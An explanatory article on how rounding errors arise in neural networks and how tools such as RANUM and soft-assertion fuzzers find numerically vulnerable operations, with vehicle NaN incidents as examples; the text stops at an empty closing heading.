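# Finding numerically vulnerable calculations in trained neural networks, and what that shows about their dependability

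## How small arithmetic errors arise and grow in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. For each new input, a computer evaluates the function by working through the same long list of additions, multiplications and other elementary operations. Computers do this arithmetic with a limited number of digits, so nearly every operation returns a slightly wrong result. Most of these errors stay harmless. An operation is numerically vulnerable if a small error, in the incoming numbers or in the arithmetic itself, can produce a large error in the result.

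Numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies the accuracy of computer calculations, has had methods for finding numerically vulnerable calculations since the 1950s, but they have been applied to neural networks only much more recently. In *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) found very few theoretical studies of the subject, as most earlier work was experimental. They cite cancer detection and self-driving cars as reasons for more theoretical work.

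### The network as a list of operations

In its simplest form a network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, then applies an activation function to every entry of the result. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. With input x, weight matrices A₁ to Aₚ and activation functions φ₁ to φₚ, the output is

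y = φₚ(Aₚ φₚ₋₁(Aₚ₋₁ … φ₁(A₁x) …)).

Many networks also contain normalisation steps, which subtract the mean of a layer's values and divide by their standard deviation to keep the values in a similar range. A classifier outputs one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the program then picks the class with the largest number, a step called argmax.

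The same description applies to large models, although they have more connections than a simple chain. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, treats a model as a numbered sequence of operations. Each operation may use the original input and any earlier result, and each adds its own rounding error to the errors already in those results.

### Rounding

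Floating-point arithmetic represents a number as a string of binary digits, the significand, multiplied by a power of two. Because the significand has a fixed length p, relative precision is about the same for large and small numbers, while the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. When an exact result falls in a gap, the computer rounds it, normally to the nearest number the format can represent.

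The IEEE 754 standard, adopted in 1985, requires each basic operation to return what an infinitely precise calculation followed by a single rounding would give. From this follows what Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, describe as the standard model:

fl(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

Here ∘ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and fl(…) for the computed value. The number u = 2⁻ᵖ is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that one rounded operation can make. Networks mostly run in the first three of these formats:

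| Format | Significand (bits) | Unit roundoff u | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 (single precision) | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 (half precision) | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 × 10⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float64 (double precision) | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

The two 16-bit formats trade range against precision differently. Bfloat16 has roughly the range of float32 but a coarser significand, because experiments at Google suggested that a narrow range harms training more than low precision does.

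The model does not cover results too large for the format, which become infinity, and its bound on relative error no longer holds for results very close to zero. The model also assumes that the hardware follows the standard. In 2023, Boldo and colleagues judged that specialised machine-learning processors were far from doing so, and that their arithmetic was so poorly documented that it was very difficult to prove anything about an algorithm running on them.

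A single layer involves many successive roundings. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of n products, and each of those products goes through at most n roundings. Together, the roundings multiply it by a factor that differs from 1 by at most nu/(1 − nu), where u is the unit roundoff and nu < 1. For a thousand terms, this bound is about 0.00006 in float32 and 0.95 in float16. In bfloat16, nu is close to 4, so the formula gives no bound. These bounds are worst cases, which assume that all rounding errors act in the same direction.

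Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates this in double precision with the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Working from left to right, the computer first adds 1 to 2⁵³. The exact result lies halfway between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. The usual rule for ties rounds it to 2⁵³, so the subtraction leaves 0. Computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead gives 1, although the two expressions are equal in ordinary algebra. Processors that split a long sum among parallel units may combine the parts in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input. The function the computer evaluates therefore depends partly on the deployment environment, meaning the hardware, software, number format and order of operations with which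 the network runs.

### Two ways to measure an error

Suppose a program returns 1.4 as the square root of 2. The forward error is the distance between the computed result and the true one, here about 0.014, or 1% of the true value. The backward error is how far the input would have to change for the computed result to be exact. Since 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96, the backward error is 0.04, or 2% of the input. Nicholas Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, traces backward error analysis to James Wilkinson, who developed it in the 1950s and 1960s.

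The condition number connects the two. It is the factor by which a small relative change in the data can grow in the result, and for a smooth function f of one variable it equals

κ(x) = |x f′(x) / f(x)|.

For the square root κ is ½ everywhere, and half of 2% is the 1% that the program got wrong. In general, for small errors,

forward error ≤ condition number × backward error.

The inequality separates two possible causes of a bad result. A large backward error suggests that the program is at fault. If the backward error is small but the forward error is large, the function itself is sensitive at that input, and a better program would help little. Backward error also helps in judging whether a calculation is accurate enough. If a sensor measures the input to one part in a thousand, a backward error of one part in a million is small enough, because the measurement introduces more uncertainty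 than the arithmetic.

The basic operation inside a layer is the dot product of a weight vector w and an input vector v. The computed value is the exact dot product of v with slightly different weights, each changed by a relative amount of at most nu/(1 − nu), so the backward error is small. If only the weights vary and the change is measured by vector length, the condition number is ‖w‖‖v‖/|w·v|, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. When the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, w·v is close to zero, so this ratio is very large and the computed value may have no correct digits. Beuzeville and colleagues derive an error theorem for a whole network by treating rounding in all the layers as small changes to the weights.

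### Sensitive functions and badly arranged calculations

The natural logarithm has condition number 1/|ln x|, which grows without limit as x approaches 1. At x = 1.0001 it is about 10,000, so a relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ in x, the most that one float32 rounding can cause, becomes a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁴ in the logarithm. *Problems and conditioning*, a textbook chapter, gives the rule of thumb that up to d decimal digits can be lost when the condition number is 10ᵈ. The loss comes from rounding x, so even a perfectly accurate logarithm routine cannot recover those digits.

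Computing ln(1 + z) for a small, accurately known z is not a sensitive problem, because the answer is nearly z itself and the condition number is close to 1. The obvious program, which adds 1 to z and then takes the logarithm, still fails. For z = 10⁻⁸ in float32, 1 + z rounds to 1 and the logarithm comes out as 0, an error of 100%. Standard libraries provide log1p, which takes z directly and returns about 10⁻⁸. Numerical analysts reserve the word "stability" for how an algorithm handles rounding errors, and in Higham's *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020) it is never a property of the problem itself.

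A calculation can have a low condition number overall and still contain a vulnerable operation. When one function feeds another, their condition numbers multiply, so an insensitive first step can offset a sensitive second one. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) uses the most trivial case, ln(eˣ), which equals x and has condition number 1. At x = 0.001, the exponential has condition number 0.001 and the logarithm has condition number 1,000. The rounding error in eˣ arises after the first step, so the exponential does not shrink it and the logarithm magnifies it a thousandfold. A search for vulnerable operations therefore has to examine the intermediate steps as well as the function from input to output.

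The most common way to lose digits is cancellation, the subtraction of nearly equal numbers. For example, evaluating 10⁶ + 0.03 − 10⁶ from left to right in float32 gives 0 instead of 0.03. Neighbouring float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the sum 1,000,000.03 rounds to 1,000,000. This rounding introduces a relative error of only 3 × 10⁻⁸. The subtraction that follows is exact, as it always is for two floating-point numbers within a factor of two of each other, but it multiplies the existing relative error by its condition number. Here that is 10⁶/0.03, or about 33 million, so the result has a relative error of 100%.

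Normalisation can cause cancellation in real networks because it needs the variance of a set of values. A convenient formula takes the mean of the squares and subtracts the square of the mean. For the three values 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002, the true variance is ⅔. In float32, numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, and if the program rounds after every step, both quantities come out as 100,020,000. The computed variance is then 0, and normalisation would next divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean from each value before squaring is mathematically equivalent, but it leaves −1, 0 and 1, from which the computer gets ⅔ almost exactly.

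### Overflow in softmax

Softmax shows a different kind of failure, in which the numbers leave the range of the format. For scores x₁ to xₙ its j-th output is

exp(xⱼ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

The exponential grows so fast that in float32 any score above 88.7 produces a number too large to represent. In float16 the limit is about 11. Trained networks can easily produce scores of that size.

Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le (2022), in *DeepStability*, ran the softmax formula as written on the scores 10, 100 and 1000. The second and third exponentials and the sum overflow to infinity. The first output is then a finite number divided by infinity, which is 0. The other two are infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined, so the standard prescribes the value NaN ("not a number"). If the scores are all very negative, every exponential rounds to zero and the program divides 0 by 0.

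Subtracting the largest score from all of them before taking exponentials fixes this. It divides the numerator and the denominator by the same amount, so the exact result does not change. The largest exponent is now 0, so no exponential exceeds 1 and the sum is at least 1. For the scores 10, 100 and 1000, the repaired program returns 0, 0 and 1, which is right to within float32 precision. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the shifted formula has an error bound broadly similar to that of the original where the original works. Another popular formula also prevents overflow but can be less accurate. It avoids the division by computing exp(xⱼ − L), where L is the logarithm of the sum. Their bound for this formula contains extra terms that grow with the size and spread of the scores, and the formula tended to produce larger errors in their experiments, because an absolute error in an exponent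 becomes a relative error in the exponential.

Kloberdanz and colleagues also examined 252 changes related to numerical stability in the code of PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine-learning libraries. Overflow was the most common type of error, at 47%, followed by loss of precision at 34% and underflow (results too small to represent) at 16%. Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. A NaN passes through almost every later operation, and researchers have found defects in real systems by searching for operations that can produce one. Lost precision leaves an ordinary-looking number, and overflow occasionally does too. Boldo and colleagues cite the function x²/√(x³ + 1), which is close to √x for large x. At x = 2⁴⁰⁰ in double precision, x³ overflows to infinity while x² does not, so the program returns 0 instead of the true value of about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

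### From one operation to the whole network

A Lipschitz constant gives a limit on sensitivity that holds for all inputs at once. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. It refers to absolute changes, whereas the condition number refers to relative ones. At a given input the condition number is at most L‖x‖/‖f(x)‖.

A bound on L is easy to find for a layered network. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the norms of all the weight matrices is a valid Lipschitz constant. This bound is usually loose, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next one stretches most. For twenty layers of norm 2, it is 2²⁰, or about a million. A small example shows how the bound can exceed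 the true constant. Suppose a network with two inputs has a first layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by ReLU and a second layer that halves the first and doubles the second. The product of the norms is 4, but the network as a whole just applies ReLU to its input, so its true constant is 1.

Even an exact Lipschitz constant covers only changes to the input. Rounding errors arise at every step, and an error made in a late layer passes only through the remaining layers. In exact arithmetic, the function (10⁶ + x) − 10⁶ equals x and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but float32 returns 0 for x = 0.03. An analysis of rounding must therefore add up the error contributed by each operation. *LAMP* (2026), a paper on running language models with a mixture of number formats, notes that worst-case bounds on this total grow exponentially with depth, and it controls the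 error at each step instead.

A classifier's final argmax depends only on the order of the scores, so it can tolerate some error in their values. If no score is off by more than e, and the best score leads the next by more than 2e, the computed class is the one exact arithmetic would give. *Spec2Weights* (2026) uses a guarantee of this type for small ReLU networks in float32. If the exact output clears the decision threshold by more than the accumulated error bound, the decision is the same for every order of summation. The proof assumes that the hardware computes in float32, so the guarantee fails on matrix units that silently switch to a shorter format. It also doesn't cover inputs near the boundary between two classes, where the lead is too small.

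### Dependability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It also gives a second definition that works as a test, under which a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability includes reliability, availability and safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, among other attributes. Under both definitions, the standard depends on how the system is used. A network that sorts holiday photographs and one that steers a car may make identical rounding errors, but the errors may be tolerable only in the photo sorter.

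Avižienis and colleagues distinguish two ways a service can fail: the system may not comply with its specification, or the specification may not adequately describe what the system was for. Numerical analysis addresses only part of the first kind of failure. It compares the computed output with the exact value of the function that training produced. If the training data taught a network to label a certain kind of tumour as healthy tissue, a flawless calculation will still return the wrong label. Beuzeville and colleagues write in their abstract that their bounds "ensure the proper functioning of neural networks once trained". This holds if proper functioning means computing the learned function faithfully, but the bounds do not ensure that the function gives right answers.

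Faithful computation still matters for dependability because nearly all other evidence about a network depends on it. Test results from one deployment environment may not carry over to another, and a mathematical proof about the exact function applies to the running program only if the program stays close to that function. Suppose engineers had found every numerically vulnerable operation in a network and bounded its effect in the environment where the network will run. What would they know about the system, and how much more would they need to show to justify trusting it?

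## Scanning a network's operations for undefined results

The easiest numerical vulnerabilities to look for are operations that can return NaN or infinity. How much rounding error a system can tolerate depends on its use, but a logarithm of zero is a failure in almost any program. An engineer can list the values that each type of operation cannot handle, then check whether the network could ever supply one. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents RANUM, a tool that automates this check. RANUM builds on DEBAR (2020), which scans a network for possible failures, and GRIST (2021), which searches for values that trigger them.

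### Numerical defects

RANUM represents a network as a graph. Some nodes hold inputs, weights or constants, and the others are operations on the values that reach them. Write fₙ(x; w) for what arrives at node n when the network has input x and weights w. Let X be the set of permitted inputs, W the set of permitted weights, and Iₙ the invalid range of the operation at n, meaning the values for which it may return NaN or infinity. Node n has a numerical defect if

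fₙ(x; w) ∈ Iₙ for some x ∈ X and some w ∈ W.

The invalid range depends on the operation and the number format. For a logarithm, it is everything below the smallest positive number in the format. For a division, it is any divisor that is zero or as close to zero as the format allows. For an exponential, it starts at the logarithm of the largest finite number. RANUM has such ranges for eight types of operation, but not for matrix multiplication, which can also overflow. If weights and inputs can be as large as 10, a dot product of 700 terms can reach 70,000, which is too large for float16.

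The user has to supply the input and weight ranges, X and W. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Li and colleagues take pixel values between 0 and 1 and weights between −1 and 1. The pixel range follows from how the program encodes images, but the weight range is based only on the observation that weights in well-trained copies typically stay within it. The scan's conclusions hold only for the ranges the user entered.

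### The interval scan

RANUM finds possible defects using interval analysis, which calculates with ranges instead of single values. It works through the graph in order, computes a range for every intermediate result, and flags each operation whose input range includes values that are invalid for it.

The worked example is a small classifier with two inputs and two classes. It multiplies the inputs by a 2 × 2 weight matrix, adds two biases and applies softmax. For each softmax output p, the program computes ln p and ln(1 − p) to calculate the training loss. All inputs, weights and biases in the example lie between −10 and 10.

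1. Each entry of the matrix product is a sum of two products. Each product lies within ±100, so the sum lies within ±200.
2. Adding a bias widens the range to ±210.
3. Softmax in float32 turns this into the range from 0 to 1.
4. The range of 1 − p is also 0 to 1.

Both ranges include 0, so RANUM flags both logarithms.

In exact arithmetic, softmax never returns 0. With scores of −210 and 210, the smaller output is about 10⁻¹⁸², but float32 cannot represent a positive number that small and rounds it to 0. Double precision can represent it, so ln p would be safe. But the larger output would still round to 1, so 1 − p would be 0.

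The two logarithms are part of the cost function, which compares the network's output with the correct label. A classifier in use has no correct label to compare its output with and normally stops at softmax, so this defect would mainly disrupt training and testing. RANUM flags it because it analyses the whole graph the program defines and treats the label as another input.

The scan is sound if each computed range contains every value that can occur, because any operation it does not flag then cannot fail for any permitted input and weights. Li and colleagues prove soundness for matrix multiplication, but their proof treats the sums as exact. A strict guarantee for the running program would also need ranges wide enough to cover rounding error.

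Storing a separate range for each of millions of values would be slow, so DEBAR and RANUM let blocks of values share one. For example, four values with ranges [−1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 2] and [−1, 0] can share the range [−1, 2]. This saves time but loses detail, which is a problem for programs whose operations are determined at run time. If the scan shows only that a loop will run between three and seven times, it cannot determine which graph to analyse. DEBAR cannot handle such programs, which are common in PyTorch. RANUM works backwards from each operation that needs exact information, such as a loop, and keeps separate ranges for all the values that feed it.

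### Fixed weights and false alarms

So far the scan has examined an architecture before training sets its weights. After training, W contains a single point, so the scan checks whether that particular network can fail rather than whether any network with the same architecture could.

When the model file contains weights, RANUM computes their ranges from the stored values. A weight tracked individually has a range of zero width, while weights tracked as a block share a range from the smallest to the largest. Suppose training gave the small classifier a weight matrix with rows (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) and biases of zero. With inputs still between −10 and 10, both scores lie within ±2 and the softmax outputs lie between 0.018 and 0.982. Neither logarithm can receive 0, so RANUM no longer flags them. This result applies only to these weights, so the engineer has to repeat the scan after any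 retraining.

Some false alarms remain even with fixed weights, because intervals give the range of each value but not how the values depend on one another. Suppose one layer copies an input x into two places, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other and adds 1. The result is always 1. If x lies between −10 and 10, interval analysis treats the copies as unrelated and gets a range of −20 to 20 for the difference and −19 to 21 for the result. The scan would flag a logarithm of this result, although the logarithm's input is always 1. Such overestimates can build up over many layers.

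DEBAR also tracks some linear relationships between values, so its ranges are sometimes tighter than RANUM's, but it supports fewer operations. Some alarms come from how the invalid ranges are defined. For example, RANUM counts 0 as an invalid input to a square root. The square root of 0 is defined, but the function's derivative there is infinite, which can disrupt training.

### Searching for a real failure

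A flag may be a false alarm, so RANUM next searches for inputs and weights that make the flagged operation fail. It first draws 100 random combinations. If none causes a failure, it takes the most promising one and adjusts it step by step, using gradients to move the value at the flagged operation towards the invalid range. GRIST also uses gradients, but it always starts from the program's own input and initial weights, so it tends to explore only values close to them.

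For the small classifier, RANUM found a weight matrix with rows (5, −5) and (−5, 5), biases of 0.9 and −0.9, and inputs of 10 and −10. The scores are 100.9 and −100.9, which float32 softmax turns into 1 and 0, so both logarithms receive zero.

Li and colleagues call such a combination a unit test. It leaves open whether training could ever produce those weights, so RANUM also looks for a training example that would. One step of training changes the initial weights w₀ to

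w = w₀ − γ ∇L(x; w₀),

where L is the training cost, ∇L its gradient with respect to the weights, and γ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The failing weights w are already known, so RANUM searches for an x that satisfies the equation. It adapts an attack that reconstructs private training data from gradients. In the example, one step with a learning rate of 1 on the inputs 5.635 and −5.635 is enough. The training example and the failing input together form a system test.

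A system test gives stronger evidence than a unit test, but it still shows only that a failure is possible. The failure occurs after a single training step on one specific example, whereas real training takes many steps on varied data. For a network with fixed weights, the search needs only an input that triggers the failure, not a training example.

### Repair by clipping

Li and colleagues found developers' fixes for 13 numerical defects from an earlier study, and 12 of the fixes restricted the range of a value in some way. RANUM does the same by clipping, which replaces any value outside a chosen interval with the nearest endpoint. The user decides whether to clip the inputs, the weights or the values just before the vulnerable operation. RANUM starts from the full permitted range, then repeatedly shifts the interval and shrinks it by a tenth until the scan shows the operation is safe.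 It is designed to keep the interval wide, because a narrow one limits what the network can compute.

Li and colleagues give two possible repairs for the small classifier. One restricts the classifier's inputs to within ±1, and the other raises any value below 10⁻³⁸ to 10⁻³⁸ before taking its logarithm. If the weights and biases can still be anywhere within ±10, the first repair works in exact arithmetic but not in float32. The scores can be 30 and −30, which puts the larger softmax output about 10⁻²⁶ below 1. Float32 rounds that output to 1, and ln(1 − p) fails as before.

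The second repair prevents the infinite result but does not make the answer accurate. In the failing test above, the correct logarithm of the smaller softmax output is −201.8, but the clipped program returns −87.5. Subtracting the logarithm of the sum of exponentials from the score, without computing softmax first, would give the correct value. Clipping can therefore replace an obvious failure with a wrong but ordinary-looking number, which a search for NaN and infinity will not find.

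### Results on 79 known defects

Li and colleagues evaluated RANUM on 63 real programs that GRIST's developers had also used. Each program contains one architecture, and together they have 79 known defects. RANUM flagged all 79, while DEBAR flagged 48. The 31 that DEBAR missed were in PyTorch programs whose graphs it could not handle, so RANUM's advantage came from covering more kinds of program and is little evidence of whether its ranges are tighter. Both tools took less than three seconds per case. These counts exclude false alarms, which Li and colleagues describe as about equally common in the two tools.

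In tests with ten runs per defect, RANUM found a failing unit test in all 790 runs and GRIST in 766, and RANUM was about 17 times faster than GRIST on average. Random sampling alone succeeded in 760 runs, so most of these defects are easy to trigger when the weights are free to vary.

System tests were harder. RANUM succeeded in 733 of 790 runs (92.78%), compared with 649 for random sampling. It confirmed 73 defects in all ten runs, two in only one or two runs, and four in none. Some of these last six defects involve operations that give the search little or no gradient to follow. Others are divisions that fail only when the divisor is extremely close to zero. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that a flag is a false alarm.

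RANUM found repairs for all 79 defects when it could clip both weights and inputs, for 72 when it could clip only weights, and for 37 when it could clip only inputs. A company that runs another developer's network and can control only its inputs would often be unable to use this method.

Li and colleagues also compared RANUM's repairs with those of human developers in the 53 cases where they found the original code. They judged that 13 of these needed no repair, for example because the project used the network only with fixed weights or because someone had planted the defect to test a tool. In 37 of the remaining 40, they rated RANUM's repair as equivalent or better. In 30 of those 37, the developers had made no repair or had used a workaround, such as a lower learning rate, that does not rule out the failure. In the other seven, the repairs were equivalent or very similar. Two of the authors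 made these judgements, and their first criterion was whether a repair is sound for every valid input, which is what RANUM is designed to guarantee. The result is good evidence that RANUM prevents undefined values more reliably than typical workarounds, but it does not show that the repaired programs give more accurate answers.

RANUM did worse in three cases. In two of them, the developers had added 10⁻⁶ to the input of a logarithm, which preserves the gradient for small values, whereas clipping removes it. In the third, RANUM restricted some weights so tightly that the network could no longer learn much.

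### Later tools

Newer tools have also found every defect in this collection, so it can no longer be used to rank the best tools. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (2025) describes a fuzzer, a program that runs software on many generated inputs to make it fail. It found all 79 defects, and another 13 in 15 real applications. One of the 13 was an infinite value from matrix multiplication, an operation missing from RANUM's list of operations with invalid ranges. The fuzzer can also detect some incorrect results that are neither NaN nor infinite. A fuzzer does not need ranges that enclose every possible value, but a defect may still exist when it finds nothing.

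Defects can also lie in the libraries that carry out a network's operations. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) reports 175 library bugs that produced NaN or inconsistent results, many of them because libraries implement the same operation differently. An architecture scan would miss these bugs because it takes each operation's behaviour as given.

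Static tools, which analyse a program without running it, need to know the range of each input. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026), when the range is unknown, these tools either report nothing or assume a range that is far too wide. The paper proposes using language models to pick out suspicious code for other tools to analyse further. Language models can recognise an unstable formula without being given ranges, but their judgements are not guaranteed to be correct.

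Simpler scanners look for known bad patterns instead of computing ranges. *Static Vulnerability Analysis of Neural Network Computational Graphs* (Harishankar, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, presents one called CGVulnScan. The tool's numerical checks look for softmax computed without subtracting the largest score, division without a small constant added to the divisor, and signs that gradients could become extremely large. It raised one numerical warning each for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 and two for EfficientNetV2-S, all image classifiers.

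The softmax check works only if the model file lists the exponentials and their sum as separate operations. Files often store softmax as a single fused operation, which the scanner can't match. Harishankar warns against reading the low warning counts as evidence that the models are numerically sound. The counts are also a poor guide to how much accuracy a model keeps at lower precision. After conversion to 8-bit integers, ResNet-50 kept 94.8% of its accuracy and MobileNetV2 only 88.2%, although each had one warning.

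Checking a network while it runs is still useful because scans can miss defects. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026) found that 12.1% of the numerical bugs in its collection involved NaN or infinity. Most large networks run on graphics processors, which have no built-in exception handling for these values, so developers must write the checks themselves.

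### NaN in vehicles

*Verification of the learned model*, University of York guidance by Khlaaf and Ryan on assuring autonomous systems, mentions a NaN that caused uncontrolled acceleration and cites a 2017 study of robot navigation bugs in simulation. A longer version of their text, in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), states only that the error "could cause" uncontrolled acceleration in a robotics system, and it cites *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018). The longer version cites the 2017 study one sentence earlier, for the general point that machine-learning software has traditional bugs. Khlaaf and Ryan probably mixed up the two references when they shortened the text.

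Hutchison and colleagues tested the software of real autonomous systems, found hundreds of bugs and analysed more than 150 of them. Koopman (2018), a co-author, described the method in slides for a NASA workshop. A test program altered messages inside the vehicle, mixing normal and exceptional values, while a monitor checked whether the system broke its safety rules. The slides list mishandled infinities and NaNs among the problems. The uncontrolled acceleration therefore most likely occurred in deliberate testing, not in a road accident. It is evidence that a NaN can be dangerous in vehicle software, but not that a neural network produced the NaN.

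A NaN contributed to a car crash in 2020 in Roborace, a competition for driverless cars. One of the team's engineers, quoted in The Drive's *why that autonomous race car crashed straight into a wall*, explained that the steering signal had become NaN during a preparatory lap with a human driver. The steering then locked fully to the right. When the car later received permission to drive itself, it accelerated normally and hit a wall.

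The car had a module for keeping values within limits, but according to Hackaday's *Fail Of The Week* (2020), the NaN passed through it. The car's data network then converted the NaN into a very large number. A simple limit check can easily let a NaN through because, under the IEEE 754 standard, NaN is neither greater nor less than any number. Tests for whether the value is above the maximum or below the minimum are both false, so the NaN is left unchanged. Clipping is therefore only reliable before the operation that could produce a NaN. After that operation, the program has to test for NaN explicitly and have a safe response ready.

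## Testing for wrong outputs that raise no alarm

Wrong answers that look like ordinary numbers are common, and a check for NaN and infinity cannot catch them. Of the 397 faults in *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection*, 45.1% showed up as wrong results. Excluding every fault that involved NaN or infinity, at least 33% gave wrong but finite numbers. In one example, a sum comes to 799.969 on a CPU but 794.618 on a GPU.

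To find such errors, a tester needs an independent way to know the right answer. The fuzzer in *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, by Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025), often compares a function with a more accurate version of it. To reach inputs that cause failures, the fuzzer uses soft assertions. An ordinary assertion is a line of code that stops a program if a stated condition, such as "the divisor is not zero", is false. A soft assertion is a small model trained to recognise the values that make one particular function fail. If the current values are harmless, it predicts whether larger or smaller values would cause a failure.

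### The DeepStability catalogue

The fuzzer examines only functions on a list of 61 that are known to be unstable. Of these, 56 come from DeepStability, the catalogue that Kloberdanz and colleagues compiled from the code history of PyTorch and TensorFlow. They searched developers' descriptions of code changes for words such as "overflow", "NaN" and "stable", then read the results by hand. Two of them judged each change independently and kept only those on which they agreed. This left 123 changes in PyTorch and 129 in TensorFlow, with the following causes:

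| Error | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow only | 118 | 46.8% |
| Loss of precision only | 86 | 34.1% |
| Overflow or underflow, depending on the input | 19 | 7.5% |
| Underflow only | 16 | 6.3% |
| Other combinations of these | 5 | 2.0% |
| Invalid input | 2 | 0.8% |
| No error (such as corrected comments) | 6 | 2.4% |

The paper's text puts underflow at 16%, but these counts include it in only 37 changes, or about 15%.

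Developers limited the range of a value, which is how RANUM repairs defects, in only 8% of the changes. They more often rewrote the formula (25%), used a longer or different number type (23%) or switched to another algorithm (17%). In 26 cases they lowered the accuracy required to pass a test, or made the program ignore a failed test or an error.

The catalogue includes only faults that someone noticed and described in one of the expected words. Silent errors are the least likely to be noticed, so the 34% figure for lost precision may well be too low.

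Sharmin and colleagues added five entries, including solvers for linear equations and a common method of choosing a network's starting weights. They tried to write down by hand which inputs make each of the 61 functions fail, but succeeded for only 11. For a function such as matrix inversion, the condition depends on how all the numbers in the matrix relate to one another, which is hard to express as a simple rule, so they trained models instead.

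### Deciding that an ordinary number is wrong

Sharmin and colleagues use six checks, five of which can catch a finite wrong value:

| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Is the output NaN or infinite? | Softmax, division |
| Is it outside the function's possible range? | A sine above 1 |
| Does it differ from the result of a rewritten formula? | Expressions that subtract similar numbers |
| Does it differ from the result of a more stable algorithm? | Matrix inversion |
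| Does it differ from another library's result? | Cosine similarity |
| Does it differ from the result with more digits? | Remainder after division |

A range check can catch some wrong remainders, but others require a comparison. Kloberdanz and colleagues list a faulty routine that gave 128 as the remainder of 2,749,682,432 divided by 36. The right answer is 20, and a range check would have caught the error because a remainder must be smaller than the divisor. Sharmin and colleagues give the example of 1,933,053,808 divided by 53, for which a float32 calculation returns 35 instead of 19. Both are possible remainders, so only a comparison reveals the error. Float32 numbers of this size are 128 apart, so the computer stores the input as 1,933,053,824, which does leave a remainder of 35. The error therefore shows that the function is sensitive to rounding in its input, not that the routine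 is badly written.

The paper's main example of a silent error involves cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. PyTorch treats any length below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸ to prevent division by zero. In a program that plans how to move resources from a source to a target, one vector had a length of about 9.2 × 10⁻⁹. PyTorch therefore returned a similarity of 0.840 instead of 0.910, so the program reported a cost of 0.160 instead of 0.090. This safeguard against NaN produced a wrong but plausible number, as clipping can. However, real data would seldom contain such a pair of vectors, because the other vector had entries in the thousands.

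Comparisons also need a tolerance, because two correct programs may round differently. When comparing libraries, Sharmin and colleagues accept a difference of up to 0.000001, whatever the size of the numbers. Near 1,000, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a disagreement in the last digit counts as a fault. Near 10⁻⁸, a result could be ten times too large and still pass. Some disagreements are not errors, and *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* traces many of these to operations that are random by design.

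A better tolerance would depend on the expected rounding error. *TTrace* (2025) sets tolerances this way for training runs spread over many processors. It compares intermediate results with those of a trusted single-processor run, using thresholds derived from an analysis of rounding. It found 14 silent faults in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, three of them new.

### Training a soft assertion

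To train an assertion, Sharmin and colleagues run the unstable function on its own, outside any application:

1. They choose 100 starting inputs from different parts of the function's range.
2. They increase or decrease each input in steps, running the function and the relevant check each time, until the outcome changes from success to failure or the reverse.
3. They label the inputs along the way. If 20 and 30 succeed and 40 fails, then 20 and 30 get the label "increase" and 40 gets "no change".
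4. They train a classifier on about 40,000 labelled inputs, holding back 30% for testing.

The inputs are usually matrices rather than single numbers. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. It did better than neural networks in pilot tests and takes less than five minutes to train per function. Each assertion then works in any application that calls the function.

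Sharmin and colleagues trained assertions for 25 of the 61 functions. The assertions are only moderately accurate, with average F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.67 for the three input sizes tested. The F1 score combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of cases caught, and its maximum is 1.

### Searching a whole application

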